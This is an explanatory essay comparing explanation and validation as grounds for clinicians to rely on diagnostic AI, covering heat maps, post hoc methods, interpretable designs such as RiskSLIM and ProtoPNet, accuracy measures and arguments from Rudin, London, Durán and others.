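# Explanation and validation as ways for clinicians to understand diagnostic AI

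## What it means to understand a diagnostic AI tool

A diagnostic AI tool is software that uses a model fitted to past cases, rather than rules written by hand, to detect, rule out or suggest a diagnosis from images, patient records or text. Clinicians usually cannot follow how it gets from a patient's data to its output. Its makers can attach reasons to the output, such as a coloured map of the image or a written rationale, or researchers can measure how often the tool is right and publish the figures. Doctors, philosophers and regulators disagree about which of the two a clinician needs before acting on the output.

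Suppose a radiologist opens the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough. At first she sees a partly collapsed lung and no infection, but the software beside the image reads "pneumonia, 0.82". She has to decide whether to change her mind, and several kinds of information might help. An engineer could tell her how the model works. The software could show why it gave this output by colouring the patch of lung that raised the score. She could learn from a published study how often patients with such an output turn out to have pneumonia. She could also check which patients the study included, which matters if her patient is a child and the study included only adults.

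Disagreements like hers happen. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, a study of software used to support young radiologists, shows a 45-year-old man's film on which the software marked a nodule in the right lung and a consolidation (a patch where something other than air fills the lung, as in pneumonia) in the left. The young radiologists had seen neither, and the senior radiologist did not confirm them. On another patient's film, the software detected a slight collection of fluid that one of the young radiologists had missed, and the senior radiologist agreed with the software. A reader looking at "0.82" does not know whether her film is more like the first or the second.

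### What the tools show their users

An image classifier, the kind of tool in the radiologist's case, gives a score to each item on a fixed list of findings. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial product, covers ten findings, including consolidation, collapsed lung and enlarged heart. According to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, it returns a score from 0 to 100 for each, with a heat map or greyscale map showing the location. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* describes its display as a second copy of the X-ray with markings, the name of each suspected abnormality and a percentage. Tools differ in what they leave out. The tool in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* calls any score above 50 positive and draws an overlay only for positive findings. The researchers had no access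 to scores of 50 or below, so they could not distinguish a 49 from a 3.

A risk score uses data from the patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to estimate the chance that the patient has, or will soon have, a condition such as sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* describes scores ranging from simple points systems to neural networks. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a simple points system that involves no machine learning. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* explains that staff add points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen saturation, need for extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. A total of 0 to 4 means low risk, 5 or 6 medium, and 7 or more high. Anyone can redo the sum and see which sign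 raised it. A neural network may give the user only a number, or a number with a list of the features that counted most.

A language model takes a question or case description in ordinary language and answers in kind, often with reasons for the diagnosis it suggests. Many current models first generate intermediate text, the "chain of thought", which shapes the answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that users often do not see this text in full. The product may hide it, show a summary by a smaller model, or display only a status label such as "analysing". The apparent reasoning on the screen may therefore be a summary of text whose connection to the underlying computation is disputed.

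### Black boxes and explanations

A black box is a model whose steps from input to output are hidden or too complex for a person to follow. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, draw on work by Burrell to list three reasons a model can be opaque: secrecy, the reader's lack of specialist skill, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and the way people reason. A company can end secrecy by publishing its code, and training can supply the skill, but neither removes the mismatch. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, add that a complete description of any program's inner workings is, strictly speaking, possible, but it might be too unwieldy for a person to understand.

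An interpretable model, such as NEWS, avoids the problem by being simple or structured enough that a person can read its workings directly. For a black box, the usual substitute is a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate procedure produces afterwards. The philosopher Creel describes a well-known example, LIME, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. LIME probes the trained model from outside, fits a much simpler linear model to its behaviour on cases close to the one being explained, and lists the three or four factors that mattered most there. For a diagnosis of flu, the list might be "sneeze, headache, no fatigue". The diagnostic model itself weighed hundreds or thousands of tiny factors, and LIME's list approximates their combined effect for cases close to this patient's.

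LIME's list is a local explanation because it concerns one output. A global explanation describes the model's general behavior, for example which features most affect its output across all patients. A factor that decides one patient's score may hardly matter for most others. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 studies of software for reading tissue slides and found mostly post hoc, local methods.

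An explanation can be tested for faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output, by covering the highlighted region and checking whether the prediction changes. Asking a pathologist whether the region makes medical sense instead tests plausibility, meaning how convincing the explanation looks to a person. A heat map that highlights the edge of the slide may be faithful, which would be alarming because the model would be relying on the edge. If a heat map highlights abnormal glands, every pathologist may find it convincing even though the glands had little to do with the prediction.

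### Reading a track record

Validation means measuring a tool's performance on cases it was not built on. It is external if the cases come from other sites, and prospective if researchers collect them after the study begins. The basic measures all come from counting. Take an imaginary study of 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
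| Tool flags the film | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Tool clears the film | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the tool flags. If it flags 90 of 100, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it clears. If it clears 855 of 900, its specificity is 95%. Either figure alone can make a tool look better than it is. Software that flagged every film would be useless despite a sensitivity of 100%. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* mentions a sepsis model with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 26%, which rarely raised a false alarm but missed about three in four septic patients.

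The radiologist knows that the tool flagged the film, but not whether her patient has pneumonia. The measure she needs is positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 90 of 135, or 67%. Unlike the other two measures, it depends directly on how common the disease is among the patients tested.

A tool is well calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that of every 100 films scoring about 0.82, about 82 come from patients with pneumonia. Its positive predictive value can still be 67%, because that figure covers all the flagged films, including those that scored just above the cut-off. But a score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* describes the Lunit tool's score as a reflection of the tool's certainty, which is less precise than a probability. The researchers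 who studied the tool with the cut-off at 50 ran no calibration analysis because they lacked the lower scores. Someone would have to count cases to find out whether 82 in 100 patients with a score of 0.82 have pneumonia, or perhaps only 60.

### Mechanism, reasons and track record

The radiologist can learn three kinds of things about the tool: how it works, why it produced a particular output, and what its track record and limits are. She can know any one of these without the others. An engineer who knows the network's design may be unable to say why this film scored 0.82. A heat map, even a faithful one, does not show how often the tool is wrong. A validation study measures the tool's performance across many patients but does not explain its output for any particular patient.

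*Before the Clinic* (2025) distinguishes between an intensive-care doctor knowing which of a patient's characteristics drove an estimate of their risk of death and knowing how the system works. One intensive-care doctor wanted the second kind of knowledge and "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are".

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that the word "mechanism" can cover. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. Having one does not guarantee having the others. For example, someone could trace an image through every neuron in a small neural network and correctly predict its classification without knowing what rule the network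 had learned. On her account, LIME provides some functional transparency, because it reveals the part of the rule that bears on one decision, but no structural transparency.

Run transparency is the kind most relevant to clinicians because it includes the data. Creel gives the example of court software that predicts reoffending and may rely on a person's prior arrests. If police arrest some groups more readily than others, the scores will be biased too, and nobody will find that bias by reading the code. Similarly, the Lunit tool's developers trained it on 262,445 X-rays, all of adults. A doctor about to use it on a six-year-old would gain more from knowing this than from seeing the network's weights.

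Creel does not think a good record can replace transparency. She was answering the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had suggested that where opacity is unavoidable, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. She grants that a system's record of success matters in judging it, but argues that access to the process helps people detect results caused by quirks of the machinery, especially when they cannot check the answer independently. She adds that some leading accounts of scientific explanation require such access.

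There is nonetheless a good argument for counting a track record as a form of transparency. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) defines a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences its purposes require. For example, a man can understand his fridge well enough to keep food fresh but not well enough to repair it. The radiologist's purpose is to decide how much weight to put on the model's output, and it helps her to know that two in three flagged patients had pneumonia, among adults in hospitals like hers. The paper also cites a sepsis tool whose users wanted to know what data the model used, how its makers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They were not interested in having the cause of the sepsis interpreted, since the treatment would be the same.

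Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, reach a similar conclusion using the example of skin cancer. A doctor using software that detects melanoma knows that it judges by appearance, as dermatologists do, and that it learned mainly from images of light skin. She therefore has reason to rely on it with some patients and be cautious with others, even without an explanation of any single output. An accuracy score alone would not have given her these reasons. Theunissen and Browning want what they call an institutional explanation, which also covers who designed the tool, how clinicians took part and how it is audited over time. They argue that without that background, accuracy scores and heat maps mean little to the doctor.

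Regulators define transparency broadly enough to cover both explanation and validation. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, by the US Food and Drug Administration and the Canadian and British regulators, defines it as the degree to which users and others receive clear information about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. *Is accuracy enough?*, a paper on AI in clinical neurophysiology, likewise includes methods of evaluation and validation under transparency and reserves "explainability" for the reasons behind an output. Lim and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a tool is transparent only if it is practical for a practitioner to know the relevant elements of its decision process. This requires an interpretable model or a black box paired with a highly faithful explanation, so a black box with no explanation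 would count as opaque even if it had excellent trial results.

The disagreement is partly about the word "transparency". Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) note in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* that it can refer to the origin of the data, the readability of the model, traceability, the communication of uncertainty or the disclosure of limitations. When they questioned 29 staff, patients and students at Geneva University Hospitals, 13 had never heard of AI transparency, yet 25 of the 29 rated it important. There is also a real difference between the kinds of transparency. A track record makes the tool transparent as an instrument, as a known margin of error does for a thermometer, but it doesn't explain a single output. Whether that is a loss depends on what an explanation would have added.

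### Where the two sides part

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Some of the dispute is about ethics and law, but much of it depends on three questions that researchers can investigate.

People who want reasons for each output generally assume that an explanation shows how the model actually produced it. If the coloured patch on an X-ray does not mark what led to the model's output of 0.82, a radiologist who studies the patch learns nothing about the model but may believe she has learned something.

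A faithful explanation does not necessarily improve decisions. Lack and colleagues observe that an explanation can be a faithful account of an incorrect output, and the reader will not necessarily dismiss that output. Clinicians can err by over-reliance, accepting the tool's advice when it is wrong, or by under-reliance, rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that only made a radiologist more willing to agree with the software would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. To improve her decisions, it has to help her distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

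Clinicians who rely on validation need a tool's tested performance to transfer to new patients, or at least need to know when it does not. The Lunit tool's original independent test used 1,015 X-rays from five institutions, and *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* then tested the same adult-trained software on children. The radiologist faces the same question on a smaller scale each time she opens a film, because her patient was not in the study.

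## The case for seeing the reasons behind a diagnosis

The radiologist may have information about her patient that the software lacks, such as a week of fever or a recent chest operation. If she could see what raised the score to 0.82, she could judge whether those facts support the output or count against it.

### Checking the output

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) illustrates the problem with the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but many may not know that the score leaves it out. Similarly, a doctor given an unexplained risk score cannot tell whether to raise her estimate because of a patient's fever, since the score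 may already reflect it.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, describe how a clinician might use an explanation to check a model's output from patient records. If the explanation picks out the patient's body mass index and blood glucose, she can consider whether the output makes sense given those values. She may also find that the model treated a laboratory result she finds worrying as harmless, and decide not to trust the model for this patient.

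Amann and colleagues, in a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, say that explanations help resolve a disagreement between doctor and tool "no matter on whose side the error in judgment is situated". Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler warn that a doctor whose diagnosis contradicts a black box can find herself in a "rationally irresolvable situation". Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient's age and background with the data behind the tool, which requires no explanation of the output. That is fair, but the comparison would only tell her whether the tool suits patients like hers, not whether the fever affected the score.

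Explanations can also expose a model that is right for the wrong reasons. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined models that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Grote (2023) recounts in *The Allure of Simplicity* that many relied on text on the film, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such features, called shortcuts, predict the diagnosis in the training data but have no stable link to the disease. Testing on more films from the same hospitals might not reveal the fault, because the shortcuts would work there too.

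In a much-cited case, a model of pneumonia severity treated asthma as protective because patients with asthma did better after hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. The philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy before explanation, argues that the model had correctly learned who dies under usual care, and that data on treatment would have removed the apparent protective effect. He may be right about the model, but a doctor using it to decide who could safely go home would still need to know how it handled asthma.

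Researchers found these faults by studying the models, not by reading the explanation of one patient's result at the bedside. In the 2026 opinion piece *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt would therefore allow post hoc explanations for auditing a whole model but never for explaining an individual prediction to a patient.

### Answering for the decision

The doctor, not the software, is responsible for the diagnosis. Herrmann and colleagues ask how anyone can hold her ultimately responsible and also "deprive a human operator from the epistemic means" to meet that responsibility. Banja, Hollstein and Bruno imagine her in court after a patient has been harmed. She could say only that the unexplained output seemed reasonable, and the patient's lawyer would cite the injury as proof that it was not.

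Yoon (2021) and two co-authors, who want interpretability to have "primacy alongside empiricism", describe two hypothetical patients harmed by faulty reasoning in validated tools. The cases differ only in how far the doctors could interpret the tools. Anyone who would hold one doctor more accountable than the other accepts that interpretability matters to accountability. That seems correct, but it does not follow that a doctor may never use a tool she cannot interpret.

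Durán and Jongsma defend the use of black-box AI by pointing out that doctors take responsibility for MRI scans without fully understanding the machines. Blackman and Veerapen also defend it, but they find the comparison weak because the radiologists who read the scans do understand the physics. They prefer to compare black boxes with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors use them and take responsibility for the results. In their view, a doctor has done her duty if she reached the decision reasonably, treating the AI's output as one piece of evidence among others.

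This reply works best when the clinician has other evidence. Grote notes that some models, such as those that predict kidney failure from health records, use so many variables that a clinician could hardly make a reliable estimate herself. She would have little evidence of her own to compare with the output.

### Consent and objection

*The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) discusses a case from Bjerring and Busch. An accurate, validated but opaque system ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor cannot explain why the system ranked that operation first. Gerdes argues that doctor and patient therefore cannot decide together, and that the patient lacks the information needed for informed consent.

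Blackman and Veerapen disagree. They point out that, by one estimate, as many as two in three patients have some symptom that doctors leave without a biomedical explanation, and doctors do not usually think that this prevents consent to treatment. They also argue that if the doctor has other grounds for recommending surgery, she can give the patient those. If she has none, she cannot assess the system's explanation either, and is relying on its track record anyway. But a doctor who cannot judge the ranking as a whole might still recognize a specific mistake. For example, if the ranking depended on a family history of cancer that a clerk had entered in the wrong file, she or the patient could spot the error at once if they saw the reason.

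Ploug and Holm propose that patients should have a right to contest an AI diagnosis. To use it, patients would need information about the health data involved, the risk of bias, the tool's accuracy and its role in the decision. Very little of this information explains how the tool produced a particular output. Most of it would belong in a good validation report, so the right to contest supports giving patients a tool's track record at least as much as giving them the reasons for a diagnosis. Gerdes doubts that many patients could use so much technical information, and thinks the list would be more useful to hospitals assessing a tool.

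She proposes combining the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would test the tool on past cases and then in a randomised trial in real care, and doctors would also have an approximate post hoc explanation to discuss with the patient. She accepts less explanation where little is at stake, as with a black box that grades knee osteoarthritis at a Danish hospital. The hospital uses the grades to sort patients whose family doctors have referred them for MRI scans.

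Rueda and colleagues make a related argument about fairness. When hospitals ration treatment, a patient who is denied it should be able to learn the reasons and challenge them, and nobody can check an opaque procedure for improper considerations. Blackman and Veerapen accept this as a reason to forbid black boxes that decide on their own. But they reply that a person who decides with a black box's help can still give reasons and hear an appeal.

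### Loss of control

Cinà and colleagues think that thorough evaluation should be the default for every tool and that explanations should not replace trials. They call the choice between evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy. They claim that clinical validation alone cannot prevent "loss of control" and that explanation helps guard against it.

The argument starts from the limits of trials. Participants are often unlike ordinary patients, results go out of date, and good trials are slow and expensive. An AI model may also become unreliable when its input data change, depend on correlations that are not causal, or work badly for some groups of patients. Because hospitals can adopt software quickly, such a fault could affect many people, so these tools need to be monitored after approval. Clinicians who see the reasons for individual outputs can notice odd ones and report them, and the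 reports may reveal a problem in the model as a whole.

Before a trial begins, explanations could also help developers discard a model whose reasons make no clinical sense, and help researchers learn which patient characteristics to balance between the groups. Cinà and colleagues also fear that clinicians who cannot engage with the software will become "mere executors" of proven interventions, and that care will become less human.

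This case depends on the quality of the explanations. An explanation that misrepresents the model would lead clinicians to look for faults that do not exist and miss some that do. Cinà and colleagues concede that this happens, that users tend to believe explanations that match their own views, and that no agreed standard exists for judging an explanation's quality. They reply that every technology has failure modes, that training can reduce misuse, and that researchers' widespread misuse of p-values is no reason to abandon significance tests. The comparison is limited because a p-value has an exact definition, which a statistician can use to show that someone has misread it. It is much harder to show a clinician that she has misread an explanation without an agreed standard.

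The clinician must also recognise what the explanation refers to. Cinà and colleagues admit that this is a serious difficulty with images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model responded to the organ's shape or to something else in the same place. A glucose level, by contrast, means the same thing in the explanation as in the patient's record. Their argument is therefore much stronger for risk scores than for chest X-rays.

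Hospitals could also monitor a diagnostic tool without explanations, by continuing to count its errors after installing it. That would catch many of the same faults, but only once the true diagnoses were known and enough errors had accumulated. A clear and faithful explanation might reveal a fault from the first few patients. Whether clinicians would notice it needs to be tested, and Cinà and colleagues offer no experiment of their own. An earlier version of their paper, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), stated that explainable AI had already improved clinicians' ability to diagnose disease, and gave a stroke-prediction model as an example. The 2025 version keeps the model as an example of a readable design but drops the claim about clinicians.

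### Rudin's alternative

Rudin agrees that black boxes are dangerous in high-stakes decisions, but she thinks explaining them is the wrong remedy. Her main argument is that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a user who does not know where it disagrees cannot fully trust it in any case.

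An explanation may predict every output of a model correctly and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Since both correlate with race in her data, an explanation could reproduce the predictions using race, which the model doesn't use.

Blackman and Veerapen think this sets the standard too high, although they deny that explanations are necessary. The ideal gas law is also a simplification, and it still explains how gases behave. But physicists know roughly when the law fails, such as at high pressure, whereas clinicians usually have no similar guide to when a post hoc explanation fails.

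Rudin proposes building interpretable models from the start. She suggests that regulators might forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Three interpretable designs

**A point-based risk score.** Doctors have written hundreds of scores like NEWS by hand. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, produces them from data. It starts with past cases whose outcomes are known and a list of possible items, and gives each item a whole number of points between −10 and 10. It looks for the set of points that minimises

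prediction error + λ × number of items with non-zero points

where λ is a penalty that the developer chooses. A larger λ gives a shorter score, because each extra item has to improve the predictions by more to earn its place.

Rudin's worked example is a five-item score that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within three years of release. A man released at 22 with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for his age and one for having at least two arrests. The table beside the score converts his two points to a risk of 73.1%. If he had been 30, he would have had one point and a risk of 50%. Each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The user can see which facts counted toward the score and which did not, and the second is just as useful to know. In medicine, a collaborator of Rudin's who had spent months trying to build a score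 by hand used the RiskSLIM algorithm to help develop a World Health Organization questionnaire that screens adults for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates named features of an image, then bases its diagnosis on those estimates. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* to grade osteoarthritis on knee X-rays. For the training films, they had radiologists' ratings of ten features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, as well as the overall grade. One network learned to estimate the ten features from the film. A second, smaller network received only those estimates and produced the grade.

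A radiologist can read the estimates and correct them. If the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she changes that value and the second network recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. The first network remains a black box, however, because the radiologist can see that it found a bone spur but not which features of the film led to that result. Koh and colleagues warn that corrections are meaningful only if the model's "bone spur" corresponds to actual bone spurs, and that unrepresentative test data can hide a mismatch.

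ProtoPNet, a prototype model, classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of its training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, 2018) demonstrated it on photographs of 200 bird species. During training, the network learns ten prototypes for each species, such as a typical head or wing. It then replaces each prototype with the closest matching patch from a training photograph of that species, so that a user can look at it.

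Given a new photograph, the network divides it into a grid of 49 patches and measures how far each patch is from each prototype in its internal representation. If the distance is d, the similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. The similarity is high for a near-perfect match and approaches zero as the distance grows. The network keeps the best match for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results for each species. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a woodpecker prototype with a score of 6.499 and the wing matched another with 4.392, and that species had the highest total.

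The model computes its prediction from these comparisons, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. But a user who sees two similar heads cannot tell whether colour, shape or texture made the network match them. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a method for explaining the prototypes after ProtoPNet has learned them, which brings back some of the post hoc explanation that Rudin wanted to avoid.

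### Whether accuracy suffers

Rudin argues that readable models are not, as a general rule, less accurate, although many researchers assume they must be. Her claim is strongest for records whose entries already mean something, such as age or blood pressure, where she says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from being able to read the models, which let them find and correct errors in the data.

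She also argues from theory that a limited dataset usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand. This is a reason to look for such a model, though there is no guarantee of finding one.

Blackman and Veerapen counter that interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them cannot be better than the best model overall. The logic is sound, but the best interpretable model could still be just as good. The argument also concerns the best possible models, while developers have to choose among models they can build and test.

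For images, the results are mixed:

| Design and task | Measure | Interpretable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, knee X-rays | Error (lower is better) | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Concept bottleneck, birds | Misclassified | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtoPNet, birds (ResNet-152 network) | Correct | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPNet, birds (VGG19 network) | Correct | 78.0% | 75.1% |

The knee X-rays are the only medical images here, and the results on them support Rudin. But they suit the design unusually well because radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade, so a disease without an agreed list of signs would be a harder test.

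In mammography, Barnett and colleagues, again including Rudin, built a prototype model that compares the edges of a breast mass with examples that radiologists had marked. Grote reports its performance as an AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The radiologists in the study reached 0.91, and the model scored about 0.07 lower. Grote adds that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared, so the study does not show whether interpretability reduced the model's performance, or by how much.

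Grote also observes that the breakthrough studies in which AI matched medical experts at reading images all used deep learning, and he doubts that a decision tree could replace such models. But Koh and colleagues list one of the studies he cites, by De Fauw and colleagues on retinal disease, as a concept bottleneck model, so a deep learning model can include a readable intermediate step. The evidence counts against replacing image networks with very simple models, but it does not rule out Rudin's broader claim.

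Accuracy is also not the only thing that affects patients. London argues that preferring a less accurate model puts them at avoidable risk. In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond that a preference for accurate black boxes "may itself constitute a form of lethal prejudice". They point out that a tool helps patients only through the people who use it, and that people respond to software differently from how they respond to their own judgment or a colleague's.

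### What interpretable models leave open

Grote favours interpretable design over both post hoc explanation and reliance on validation, but his support is conditional. He separates simple models, such as short decision trees, from deep networks with a readable part, such as the mammography model. He thinks only the second kind is realistic for many clinical tasks, but its benefits are harder to establish. He finds no clear boundary between a map built into a network's last layers and one that a separate program adds afterwards, and asks whether the built-in map is more faithful.

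A clinician who can read a model can still miss its mistakes. Grote cites experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people had trouble detecting errors even in quite simple interpretable models, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A decision tree with hundreds of branches may be no easier to follow than a black box. Medical knowledge is also incomplete, so a doctor who sees exactly which features a model used may still not know whether those features are related to the disease.

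Grote wanted studies of whether the mammography design gives developers better control over the model, and whether it leads clinicians to make fewer diagnostic errors than post hoc explanations do. If an interpretable model proved less accurate, he thinks choosing whether to use it would be a value judgment. He would give up some peak performance for a model whose workings he knows reasonably well and whose results are stable from one hospital to the next. He expects interpretable models to have that stability, but only testing in several hospitals could confirm it.

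## The case for relying on tested performance

Some philosophers, doctors and lawyers think a clinician needs only good test results to rely on a diagnostic AI. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. It holds that a clinician is justified in using a black box's output once the tool has met the standards of safety and reliability that medicine sets for drugs and devices. The Explanation View also requires a post hoc explanation of why the tool produced that output. If the Validation View is right, the radiologist looking at "pneumonia, 0.82" needs good studies of the software but not the coloured patch.

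### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London (2019) uses both drugs to argue against the idea, which goes back to the ancient Greeks, that experts should be able to explain why their advice is right. He thinks the idea suits bridge-building, because structural engineers know which loads and materials matter and can calculate whether a design will stand. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease, so in medicine the results of careful tests are often more dependable than the theories behind them.

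Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. When many expected vitamins to prevent disease, researchers tested large doses of beta-carotene and retinol in people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the control group.

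But these were theories about disease, whereas a heat map or a feature score is a claim about software. A false theory of breast cancer does not show that knowing how a model reached its output is useless. London argues for that separately, citing a model that linked a negative cocaine test in a patient's record with a higher chance of returning to hospital. A doctor who learns of the link knows something true about the model, but not why those patients come back or what would keep them out of hospital. London fears that readable models lead people to treat such links as causes. The danger is greater for a risk score that might guide treatment than for a chest X-ray, where the radiologist uses the heat map only to check whether the software responded to a shadow that she would also call pneumonia.

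London wants regulators to limit each tool to the tasks for which someone has tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would look for circumstances in which a tool becomes inaccurate and test it on data from varied settings. Before hospitals adopted it, researchers would compare it with usual care in prospective trials that measured patients' health, and audits would continue afterwards. Excellent results on one hospital's archived data would not be enough to meet this standard.

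Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, compare AI with acetaminophen (paracetamol). Scientists still disagree about how the drug relieves pain, but doctors know that it is safe and effective because numerous randomised trials have tested it. Ghassemi and colleagues want AI to be tested in the same way, with "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible and evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not bear more of the harm. They accept that explanations can help developers build fair and reliable models, but they reject using an explanation to justify one output for one patient. In a passage that Mayo (2022) quotes in *The AI/ML Wars*, they complain that explanations come with "no performance guarantees" and that researchers rarely test them.

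### Ersatz understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) add in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that an explanation can leave a clinician worse off than having no explanation. A post hoc explanation only approximates the black-box model, so it may not give the actual reasons for the output, but the clinician still feels that she understands it. They call this "ersatz understanding".

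Those who favor relying on tested performance also doubt that explanations help after a mistake. An investigator would have only an approximate account of how the model works, and a modern system may combine several black-box models, each needing its own partial explanation. People are prone to combine such partial explanations into a convincing but unreliable account. If regulators required explanations, developers would also have to avoid models that a simple model cannot approximate, which could reduce accuracy in reading images or genetic sequences.

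These criticisms mostly don't apply to interpretable models. Babic and colleagues would insist on an interpretable model if a hospital with too few dialysis machines used predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one. They think patients should be able to know the rules beforehand, even if the predictions are somewhat less accurate. For diagnosis they put accuracy first. Their example is RhythmAnalytics, a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of abnormal heart rhythm from electrocardiograms.

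They compare medical AI to a "credence good", which people accept because they trust someone else's judgment of it. Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. It is normally enough for them to know that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug and that other experts have examined it.

Their own paper shows a weakness in the comparison. By 2021, the agency had cleared most AI devices by a route that asks the maker to show substantial equivalence to a product already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who trusted cleared software as she trusts an approved drug would have been assuming a trial that the agency usually hadn't required. The case for trusting the experts depends on the experts having run such trials, and Babic and colleagues accordingly ask for more of them, at least for higher-risk devices.

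### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the Validation View a philosophical basis. Reliabilism, a position in the theory of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe the process. Someone who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there without knowing any optics. Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism, and Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI. They imagine a black box, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

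The formal definition separates reliability from luck:

P(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | an unreliable process produced the first results by luck)

Suppose two programs have each given the right dose to 20 patients, one because it is good at the task and the other by chance. Their records are identical, but only the first program gives the staff good reason to expect the right dose for the next patient. They therefore need evidence that the successes came from a reliable process. Durán and Jongsma take over four kinds of evidence, called reliability indicators, from the earlier work on simulations. Applied to the radiologist's software, they might look like this:

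| Indicator | Meaning | Example for a chest X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with real data | Counting errors on films with a confirmed diagnosis |
| Robustness analysis | Checking whether a result is an artefact of the model | Checking whether a slight change in brightness alters the score |
| History of implementation | Past successes and failures in designing, coding and running such systems | Reviewing how similar networks have performed |
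| Expert knowledge | Specialists' evaluation and approval | Having senior radiologists review the findings |

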